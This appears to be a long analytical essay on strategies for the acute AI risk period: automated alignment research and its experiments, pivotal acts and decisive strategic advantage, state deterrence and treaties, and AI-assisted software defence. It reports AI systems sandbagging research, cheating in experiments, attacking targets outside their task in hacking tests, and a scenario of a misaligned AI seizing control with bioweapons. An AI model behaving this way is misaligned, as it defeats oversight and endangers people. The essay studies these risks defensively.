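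Leike took the idea to Anthropic, where he now leads the Alignment Science team. He still doesn't think the field is ready to align systems smarter than people. He is more hopeful about the "much easier" job of building a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it well.

### What people can check

Carlsmith argues that building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself be such a researcher. People might be able to build the researcher even if they could never align a superintelligence unaided, though it doesn't follow that the researcher could then align one.

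He lists several ways the plan could fail. The AI may not be good enough at research, though he doubts this would be the final obstacle. A rogue AI would probably have to solve alignment too if it wanted successors that shared its goals, so an AI that could take control from people could probably also do the research. This argument is weaker if the AI could get by with copies of itself. A capable AI might deliberately do poor work. It might also never learn to do good work, because alignment is a young field with few examples and few experts to give feedback, or because nobody does the tedious work of setting everything up. Even a trustworthy AI researcher might get too little time or computing power, or the problem might be too hard for any researcher only as good as the best humans.

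Carlsmith spends most of the essay on another possibility, that people can't tell good research from bad. How serious this is depends on the kind of research. Take sycophancy, an AI's habit of agreeing with whatever its user believes. Researchers can count how often a model does this and try to reduce the number. They can also study why training produces the habit, which requires experiments whose results other scientists have to interpret, as in biology. And they can ask whether a model that never flatters anyone would be safe to put in charge of other AI systems. If no experiment can answer that before someone has to decide, people can only reason and argue about it.

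Carlsmith calls the last kind conceptual research and compares it to philosophy, where people still disagree about very old questions. He is much more optimistic about the other two kinds, because a number is easy to check and scientists have a good record of judging experimental work. The AI also only has to match the best human experts, so people would be judging research of roughly the kind they already produce. However, alignment researchers disagree about which of their own work is good. They also usually know that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, but may not know this about an AI.

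He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, AI systems could run thousands of debates on questions with known answers, find out which rules help judges most, and use those rules for questions that nobody can test. The last step is the weak point, because rules that help people judge claims about chemistry might not help them judge claims about what makes a mind safe.

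How much this matters depends on how much conceptual research the problem needs. Some researchers think only conceptual research counts, and others think it is irrelevant. Carlsmith expects that aligning a superintelligence will take some, but he is cautiously optimistic that building the first trustworthy AI researcher will mostly take experiments. He asks how much untestable theory people needed to build rockets and nuclear reactors. However, engineers could learn from rockets that exploded. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but says they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then.

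### Work that looks finished

Wentworth objects that AI systems may produce alignment research that looks good to the people who asked for it but misses the hard problem. This can happen without the AI intending it, because people reward what they recognise as progress, and a developer who doesn't understand the hard part can't ask for it or notice that it is missing. For example, an AI might deliver a training method that removes every kind of lie people know how to detect. The test results would look excellent, and the developer might think the problem was solved.

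In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine this danger in more detail. They imagine a series of AI systems in which each one helps people assess whether the next is safe, and they assume that none tries to sabotage the work. The assessments could still be badly wrong, because they rest on judgements that people often get wrong, such as how well a laboratory test predicts behaviour in the world. Later work exposes such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment people might discover them only after deploying a misaligned AI.

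One of their reasons, that training on human judgement leaves the mistakes people don't notice, applies directly to approval-bounded agents. Outcome-based training does not solve the problem either, because the outcome that matters is whether a powerful AI turns against people once it is free to act, and nobody can safely use that as a training signal. Developers can reward results on tests, but someone still has to judge whether the tests measure the right thing. For conceptual research, then, an approval-bounded agent is at little disadvantage to a rival, which would also have to learn from what people thought of its work.

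Even research without any mistakes can mislead people if they add it up wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next AI is safe. To put numbers on this, suppose that an overseer begins by thinking the AI is as likely to be safe as not, and that each paper's result is three times as likely if it is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become

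$$3^{10} = 59{,}049 \text{ to } 1$$

If all ten papers depend on the same doubtful assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one. The odds that the AI is safe are then about 3 to 1, which leaves a 25% chance that it is unsafe. AI systems that do research may make this problem worse, because copies of one model are likely to share assumptions and can write far more papers than anyone has time to compare.

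A long series of assessments adds to the risk. If each one has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row right is about 60%. Later systems might find earlier mistakes, but a system that people wrongly judged safe would be a poor choice for checking the next one.

### When a score decides

The most impressive results so far come from research in which a computer could measure success. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, took up a problem that the OpenAI team had introduced in 2023. A weak model teaches a stronger one, as people may one day have to teach AI systems smarter than themselves, and the aim is for the student to do better than its teacher. The score is

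$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

where the ceiling is how well the student does when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 70% scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing what they found. After five days and about $18,000, they reached 0.97. The copies did much worse when they all started from the same instructions, because they soon settled on similar ideas.

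Some ideas worked that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. An overseer who approved only ideas she believed in would have rejected them. But each training run took less than two hours, so a sensible overseer could have approved many ideas she thought unlikely to work. The agents also did worse when people prescribed a fixed workflow. A very strict overseer might have a similar effect, although approving steps is not the same as prescribing them.

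Four months later, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, applied the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking. For each kind, four copies of Claude Opus 4.8 first surveyed the literature. Five more copies then tried to train the behaviour out of a small model. Each of the five chose a method, wrote a short paper explaining it, and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents posted it for the others to see. They repeated this process for up to two days.

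Chen and colleagues scored each method on three to five tests of the same behaviour. They measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed on each test, and took the geometric mean. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two of three tests and none on the third scores zero, where an ordinary average would give it 53%. The agents therefore had to improve the behaviour on every test. The rules also excluded any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

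The agents improved all ten behaviours. According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. These methods also beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours on a test the agents had never seen. They did so again in nearly every version of an audit in which another AI tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation. When the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

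For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. Each had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers could not see how their ideas scored and try again. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both kept the model's abilities intact and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

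A rough calculation shows how much the number of attempts matters. The agents' best method was the best of about 150, against roughly four human ideas for each behaviour. If human and AI ideas were equally good and their scores varied at random, an AI idea would come first about

$$\frac{150}{154} \approx 97\%$$

of the time, and would win all seven contests about four times in five. So the result is weak evidence that the agents had better ideas. It is much better evidence that they could try a lot of ideas cheaply, at about $4 an hour for each agent against the $150 an hour that the researchers received.

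This looks like labour-limited work. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own honest answers, an approach that builds on published research. An overseer who knew the literature could have judged most of these proposals before anyone ran them, especially since each came with a short paper that the agent could not change afterwards. At 20 minutes per paper, one person would need about 13 working weeks to read all 1,601 papers from the whole project. In the experiment, AI monitors approved methods based on whether they followed the rules and matched their descriptions, not whether they were promising. Chen and colleagues later searched all the attempts for cheating and found it in 2.4%.

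### From small models to stronger ones

Alignment research has to work on systems more capable than those already tested. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than the ones in their experiment, and it improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that the trial may have been too simple, but says that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

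Chen and colleagues had more success. Their agents' methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had trained. The researchers also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5 on an index of general ability (158 against 156). In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples, and the best one brought the model to 65% on an audit of all ten behaviours. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

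This is the closest anyone has come to testing the plan of having a weaker AI help make a stronger one safe. But the gap in ability was very small, and the early version had already had some training related to alignment. Sonnet 5 was also working to raise its score on the same audit that then measured its success, so the result may not hold outside that audit.

People already knew how to measure the ten behaviours, a qualification missing from the title of Anthropic's announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). A stronger system might fail in a way nobody has seen before, and the agents would then have no score to improve. Some failures might also appear only after an AI has worked on something for days. With half-hour training runs, five agents can try 150 methods in about 15 hours. If each trial took two days, the same search would take 60 days.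 Research on making AI more capable often gets faster feedback, so alignment research could fall behind even if AI did both.

### When experts decide

Claude Opus 4.8 did far worse when people judged the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave it the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but were not yet public. One was whether people can control the personas, or characters, that a language model can adopt. The other was how to detect when a model is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days for each question and $3,000 for running the model, plus money for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for the conference.

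The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers liked the agents' first ideas, which resembled what the authors had tried at the start. But both rejected the papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents had given up too early. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tested a few possible warning signs, found that none worked, and concluded that no such sign existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". This mistake would be especially dangerous in alignment research. An AI that tested a system for deception in six ways and found none might report that the system was honest, when it had only shown that those six tests detected none.

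AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults to the agents. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a better approach. An approval-bounded agent might have done better under a good overseer. If an expert had looked at the plan after five hours, she could have refused to approve it and asked for better data. This would have taken her much less time than doing the research, but she would have needed to know the subject well.

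The experiment also gives some support to the idea that people can judge AI research, since the experts easily saw that the papers were bad. But they had spent months on the same questions, and the papers were badly written as well as wrong. Nobody has tested whether they would have caught one serious hidden flaw in a well-written paper. The AI reviewers' record is even less informative, because a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well on two bad papers.

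Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They got similar results on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Better models may soon do better, so the result is a poor guide to what AI can do in a few years. It does suggest that a high score on measurable alignment tasks is weak evidence of ability in open-ended research, since the same model produced both results.

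AI companies report faster progress in their own research. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, as rated by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said the same month that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People had to intervene in more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Both companies measured their own progress, and their figures cover AI research in general. A company could automate most of its work on making models more capable and still have people doing the difficult part of alignment.

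### Who chooses the measure

Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which their agents started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which they did not, and found that the agents did no better with the human idea. They suggest that such agents may not need experienced people to guide them. By contrast, *Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) reports that people still play "a pivotal role" when AI agents do research, particularly in coming up with ideas.

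The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because *Aligning Autoresearch* studied the creation of new benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), whereas in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people chose the benchmarks before the agents began. Those agents started with a definition of success and only had to find a way to meet it.

In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that people thinking about automation should group benchmark design with conceptual research, although today researchers often design benchmarks alongside their experiments. He expects AI agents to take over much of the experimental work as they become more capable, and says that choosing what to measure is often the hardest part.

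An approval-bounded agent could still help with that part. It could collect reports of strange behaviour, propose a hundred benchmarks, and explain what each one would miss. An overseer could read the proposals, try the best of them on models already known to be deceptive or honest, and throw out any that failed to distinguish the two. But the models she can safely test are weaker than the one she is worried about, and she would have to decide for herself whether a benchmark that works on the weaker models would also work on the stronger one.

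## Decisive strategic action against rival developers

A careless developer could ignore even a proven alignment method, and someone might then have to force that developer to stop. Several of the pivotal acts people have named therefore involve overpowering other people, including some with armies.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the power this would take a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined in 2014 as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, 2023). That paper narrows the definition to having an effective answer to every move opponents could make. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder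 than threatening to destroy it, since the winner may also have to withstand every later attack.

Melting the GPUs requires an advantage of this kind, because their owners include large companies and nuclear-armed states that would fight back. Preventing every hostile superintelligence by force also requires it. Enhancing human intelligence or uploading researchers doesn't, unless the researchers have to hold off other developers while they work. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), whoever gained such an advantage from superintelligence could stop all other AI programs by threats or fighting.

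### How large the advantage must be

In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, participants discussed a team with a billion-dollar budget that becomes 10,000 times as productive. Christiano noted that the team would then produce the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, still a modest share of a world economy of nearly $80 trillion. With a 1,000-fold increase, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to lose its assets to someone else's army than to seize everyone else's assets. His main exception was a sudden jump in capability that took the world by surprise.

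Others in the group mentioned the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men twice defeated an empire of millions. Critics replied that disease and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spanish. The example is still worrying, because an AI might find allies too.

A nuclear power would be harder to overcome than the Aztecs were. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. The lead would also have to last. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) doubts that a small lead is usually enough, and says that even a large one may take time to have any effect. The owner might not gain the advantage, either. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own,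 which could make the strategy of seeking such an advantage "fundamentally flawed".

### What such action asks of an agent

Rival governments would try to find out what an agent was planning and then do whatever its overseer had not expected, which the fungus in the wheat experiments cannot do. The overseer approves each step based on how much she expects it to help, and this is much harder to predict when other people are trying to make the step fail.

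Humans are supposed to be able to predict the long-term strategies of an agent trained with MONA, so people working for rival governments could presumably predict them too. A plan that works only if nobody can predict it may therefore be beyond such an agent. AlphaGo's move 37 would probably be beyond it as well.

This limit is easy to exaggerate, because the overseer can read the agent's explanation of a plan and opponents can't. The staff who planned the 1944 Normandy landings understood the plan well, but the German command still expected the main attack near Calais. An agent limited to what its overseers approve would lose only the plans that they couldn't understand either.

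Secrecy causes a different problem. An overseer can judge an unfamiliar plan better if she consults experts, pays for research and runs tests, but each of these lets more people know about it. Suppose that everyone who knows has an independent 2% chance of revealing the plan within a year. With five people, the chance of a leak is about 10%. With a hundred, it is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%$$

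Governments at war have kept larger secrets than this, but secrecy would be harder for a company whose employees can resign and talk to journalists. The overseer would also have to reward the agent for misleading outsiders, and an agent that learned to fool a rival's experts might be able to fool the overseer.

Speed is a problem mainly because opponents have a strong incentive to create situations that the agent did not practise in training. The agent must then either wait for the overseer to judge the situation herself or act on learned behaviour that nobody has judged for such a case, where a mistake might start a war.

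### Why other states would resist

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects that anyone with the power to enforce one limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers, could also "arbitrarily dictate a new world order", so states would be right to see that power as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, and how strongly governments would respond to the possibility.

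Even if machines that could only melt chips would not let anyone run the world, other governments would have to take the developer's word that the machines could do nothing else, and the AI that designed them could presumably design others.

Christiano would rather influence policy in the usual ways. He admits that a policy strong enough to help would be an unusual success by historical standards, and that countries have often failed to coordinate even when the stakes were clear and there was less temptation to cheat. He still gives policy success much better odds than Yudkowsky gives survival. He says someone would need to be extremely confident about the details of politics to prefer taking decisive power, and he doubts that Yudkowsky knows enough about government to justify that confidence.

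### The harm done by intending it

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. According to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, if a laboratory intends to burn all the world's GPUs, other laboratories will fear that it might destroy the world by mistake, and will become more desperate to carry out their own pivotal acts first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders, who might well unnerve its chief executive.

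Critch expects such a team to distrust outsiders and, as it grows, its own members. If the team gained the power it wanted, it would feel pressure to use that power before anyone could respond. He doesn't object to society having some way to shut down runaway AI in an emergency, but he thinks AI companies should not build it. Instead, they could show influential outsiders what their systems can do, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

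One commenter replied that, despite plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for regulation, the world has not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make germs more dangerous in order to study them. The commenter expected a ban on dangerous AI to be even harder to achieve, because people already know why plagues are frightening and nobody expects gain-of-function research to make a fortune.

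This is a good reason to doubt that demonstrations alone would be enough, but weaker evidence that rival states can never restrain themselves, since gain-of-function research doesn't threaten to put one government at another's mercy. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences because each feared what the other might do if it were protected from missiles.

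Critch replied that the commenter was judging the act without the damage done by preparing for it. The commenter answered that even allowing for that damage, aiming to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than joint action by governments. This is a very strong claim. Two orders of magnitude is a factor of 100, and nothing can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the claim implies that joint action has less than a 1% chance.

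Another participant argued that every government would afterward treat the developers as an enemy and start rebuilding its chip factories. The developers would therefore need an AI that could defeat all the world's armies, and they might then have to govern. This participant did not find it obvious that doing all this safely would be easier than persuading governments.

*Claim*, a forum post about pivotal acts and racing, models Critch's worry as a game between two equally capable developers. With probability $p$, racing causes a catastrophe worth −1 to both. Otherwise someone builds a friendly AI, which is worth $u_1$ to its developer and $u_2$ to the other. If neither races, both get 0. A developer that races alone can expect

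$$(1-p)\,u_1 - p$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p$ is 0.4 and that the winner will control all other AI development, so winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −0.5. Racing alone is then worth 0.2, compared with 0 if neither races, so each developer has a reason to start. Once one starts, the other can expect −0.7 if it holds back and −0.25 if it joins, assuming that joining adds no danger. Both therefore race, and both can expect to do worse than if neither had.

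If the winner would instead leave the loser alone, winning might be worth 0.4 and losing 0.3. Racing alone would then be worth −0.16, so neither developer would have a reason to start. A credible plan to control everyone else can therefore cause a race that would not otherwise happen. But the model leaves out the third developer who races anyway, the one Yudkowsky worries about.

### Whose approval

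The approval that trains an approval-bounded agent comes from the people who operate it. The public and governments may know nothing about the actions that affect them. A company's staff could understand every step of a plan to disable its rivals' computers, rate each step highly, and consult nobody outside the company. This training can work as intended, protecting operators from plans they don't understand, and still not protect anyone else from a plan like this.

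An AI could also have public approval without any overseer judging its steps. For example, a parliament might vote to let a security agency use an AI trained on outcomes, whose plans nobody at the agency could understand.

An agent could also have both kinds of approval. Suppose officials from several rival countries jointly oversee an agent, which earns reward only for steps they all consider good. The agent could hardly learn to act secretly against any of those countries, but it could still learn to draft terms for an agreement or propose inspections, which would require much less secrecy and speed.

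### Deterrence between states

States can already interfere with one another's AI projects without help from AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that they would do so if one of them tried to dominate the rest, and calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state's rivals are in danger whether its project succeeds or fails, because a state that controls a superintelligence can dictate to them, and a superintelligence that no one controls threatens everyone. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project before it is finished, by covert sabotage if possible and by military force as a last resort. A state that expects this has little reason to begin. They think this deterrence is already the default, because a very large data centre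 is hard to defend. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long, and rivals could still sabotage it during construction or recruit someone inside.

They think states must work to maintain deterrence. They want states to make clear in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a facility that only runs chatbots.

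One difficulty is that a state can expect an attack if *any* rival finds its project unacceptable. Suppose five rivals watch a harmless project, and each has an independent 5% chance per year of wrongly deciding that it is dangerous. The chance that at least one acts on the mistake is about 23% a year. Inspections would make such mistakes less likely, but states would have to agree to them. It is also harder to tell when an AI project has become dangerous than when someone has launched a missile, so a rival could just as easily wait too long to act.

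*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but says that it risks military escalation and would probably slow AI development without stopping it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves say that they do not intend the standoff to last for decades. They hope that states will use the time to agree on ways of checking one another's projects. Deterrence alone might therefore lengthen the acute risk period without ending it.

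### A treaty with numbers in it

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training a new AI with more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model from 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. People could keep using existing models.

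Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful AI chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, the 16 chips would take about two years to reach the upper limit.

This margin would shrink as people found better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. In five years it would fall by

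$$3^5 = 243$$

so a model that now takes $10^{24}$ operations would take about $4 \times 10^{21}$, which is too few to need approval. The same 16 chips could train it in three days. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, which might be practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

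*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, with the power to lower the computation limit as methods improve. This might avoid some restrictions on research, but only until the limit fell to what ordinary computers can do.

The obvious objection to the MIRI draft is that a government able to track chips and question researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply is slightly at odds with their main fear, that nobody would control it.

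Hendrycks and his co-authors object to a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and that, without verification, each side would assume the other was cheating. The draft responds with inspections, and with sanctions that could escalate to disrupting a project by other means. The two proposals are therefore more alike than they first appear, though Hendrycks and his co-authors use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, while the draft starts with inspections and keeps force in reserve. Neither proposal reduces military demand for the technology.

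The draft also does not require destroying the chips, so a country that withdrew might be able to train a dangerous AI quickly. If everyone dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose the milder approach so that people could keep using today's AI, and they are optimistic that inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

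Officials can understand both proposals, so if either would end the acute risk period, or delay it for long enough, the obstacle is a lack of political agreement rather than of a more capable machine. That agreement is a long way off. Scher and colleagues say that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development, and the pauses and accords of 2026 are far more limited than their draft. The researchers suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

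Defenders of pivotal acts can reply that a treaty enforced with today's tools would not last until alignment research was ready. One person who made this argument proposed strengthening enforcement with limited AI systems. An approval-bounded agent could do some of that work, such as comparing chip sales with shipping records and electricity use and flagging warehouses that use too much power, while inspectors from both sides checked its reasoning. It could not decide what to do if the inspectors found a nearly finished secret project. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might then have to weigh the danger of that project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves.

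## Defensive technologies

Defensive technologies could make the world harder to harm. They don't require a treaty, which governments may take years to agree on, or one developer overpowering everyone else, which few people want. Cleaner indoor air and more secure software, for example, protect people regardless of who attacks them. People already understand most of the ideas involved, so an approval-bounded agent could probably do a lot of the work. However, this work might only make the acute risk period less deadly, not end it.

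### Defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. He calls this d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He wants to shift the offence–defence balance, which is how hard it is to do harm compared with preventing it, towards defence. Effective altruists had already argued for a similar idea, called differential technology development. Buterin puts more weight on protection that does not depend on a central authority, because the authority may itself become the danger. He gives the example of Switzerland, which can leave much of its power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade.

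According to Buterin, the people who want a pivotal act also hope for a world that favours defence, but they would create it through one action by one AI. He thinks the main practical problem is that nobody trusts any particular group with that much power. In each of nine small social media polls he ran, most people preferred delaying advanced AI by ten years to letting a single group monopolise it.

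Buterin admits in the essay that protective technology does not deal with superintelligent AI. In *d/acc* (2025), he says the most compelling criticism he received was that people may have only a few years, too few to build all this protective technology. He answered with two proposals for slowing down dangerous technology. One is to make the owners of equipment legally liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe, giving them a reason to secure it. The other, for use only if liability is not enough, is the ability to switch off 90–99% of the world's AI computing power for a year or two at a critical moment.

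Buterin made his boldest claims in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In the scenario's bad ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 comes to run much of the world. In 2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, then triggers them. Buterin objects that only the leading AI in the scenario seems to benefit from the new technology. He says that if the strongest AI can cover the plains with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

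He does not think the defences have to be perfect, because an AI that already has a powerful position might not risk an attack with a good chance of partly failing. But he names three conditions: Consensus-1 must not control every local police force and army, be able to hack all the defences at once, or persuade people that they need no defences.

### Proving and patching software

The second of Buterin's conditions depends on software. Many break-ins start with a stolen password or a deceived employee, but others exploit programming mistakes. Formal verification is the most thorough remedy for these mistakes. Engineers specify what the program must do, then prove mathematically that the code does it, and a computer checks the proof.

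The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what every other program can access. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C code and that the proof had taken about 20 person-years. Nearly half of that time went into reusable tools and methods. At 435 lines per person-year, it would take about 1,230 person-years to verify the roughly 535,000 lines of Bun, the program that Sumner's agents translated in 11 days.

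Formally verifying software mostly takes labour, and the amount needed may fall quickly now that AI systems can write long proofs for a computer to check. An overseer would need to read the specification and know what it left out, but she would not need to read the proof. The original seL4 proof, for example, assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly, so it offered no protection against an attacker who found a fault in either.

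Patching is cheaper, because it repairs one flaw at a time. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, tested automatic patching in a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. In the final, AI systems from seven teams searched 54 million lines of real software in which the organisers had planted flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives these results for all the teams together:

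| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 | |
| Found | 54 | 86% |
| Patched | 43 | 68% |
| Real flaws found that nobody had planted | 18 | |

The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its October update, gives 77% and 61% because the organisers first announced that they had planted 70 flaws. It also attributes the seven teams' combined results to one AI system. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. Computing and model fees for the whole final came to $359,000, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. CyberScoop reports that the systems patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java programs but none of the six in C programs.

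A patch that passes the tests may still be wrong. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, ran two simpler patching agents on the same 63 flaws and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without fixing its cause. One prevented a crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of images.

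The second agent's model fees came to $222, but checking its patches took a person-week, or about 40 minutes per patch. An overseer can therefore approve automatic patches one at a time, but her time soon costs more than the patches. The agents used a model from early 2025, so newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) calls for systems that prove a patch introduces no new flaw and breaks nothing that worked before, which would spare the overseer much of this checking.

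Attackers can also waste reviewers' time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that a language model can write a plausible but false report of a flaw in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to disprove it. Anyone with access to a model could overwhelm the reviewers of an important program with such reports.

### Attack, discovery and repair

AI also makes attackers more capable. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that models were doing better on its hacking tasks than the earlier trend implied. In September, according to The Next Web, the institute described tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task by tampering with software those targets relied on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs. The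 tests were simulated, so they are better evidence of what the model can do than of how it would fare against alert defenders.

Contests between AI agents are more encouraging. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports on 23 of them, in which defending agents patched 54.3% of the flaws and attacking agents gained a first foothold through 28.3%. When defenders also had to keep their services running and let nobody in, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) concludes that attackers do not inevitably have the advantage. That seems fair, but a sizeable difference could easily go unnoticed in only 23 contests, so the results do not show that the two sides are equal.

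*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show why the result depends on several speeds at once. A simplified version is enough to see the point. Suppose one attacker begins to exploit a flaw, and the number of attackers then grows at a rate $g$ per day. Defenders discover the flaw at a rate $d$ and, once they know about it, patch it at a rate $p$. If $g$ is smaller than both, the average number of attackers by the time the patch is in place is

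$$\frac{d}{d-g} \times \frac{p}{p-g}$$

With invented rates of 0.1 for attack ($g$), 0.15 for discovery ($d$) and 0.2 for patching ($p$), the average is 3 × 2, or 6. If AI doubles all three rates, the average is still 6, though everything happens in half the time. But if AI doubles the rates of attack and patching and raises discovery only to 0.18, attackers multiply faster than defenders discover flaws, and the average has no upper limit. The numerical example in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* has a similar result, in which faster patching does not help because discovery has become the bottleneck.

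According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly holds that defenders will succeed if they adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. The paper also cites Google's claim that in 2025 one of its AI agents foiled an attempt to exploit a real flaw, which Google called the first case of its kind.

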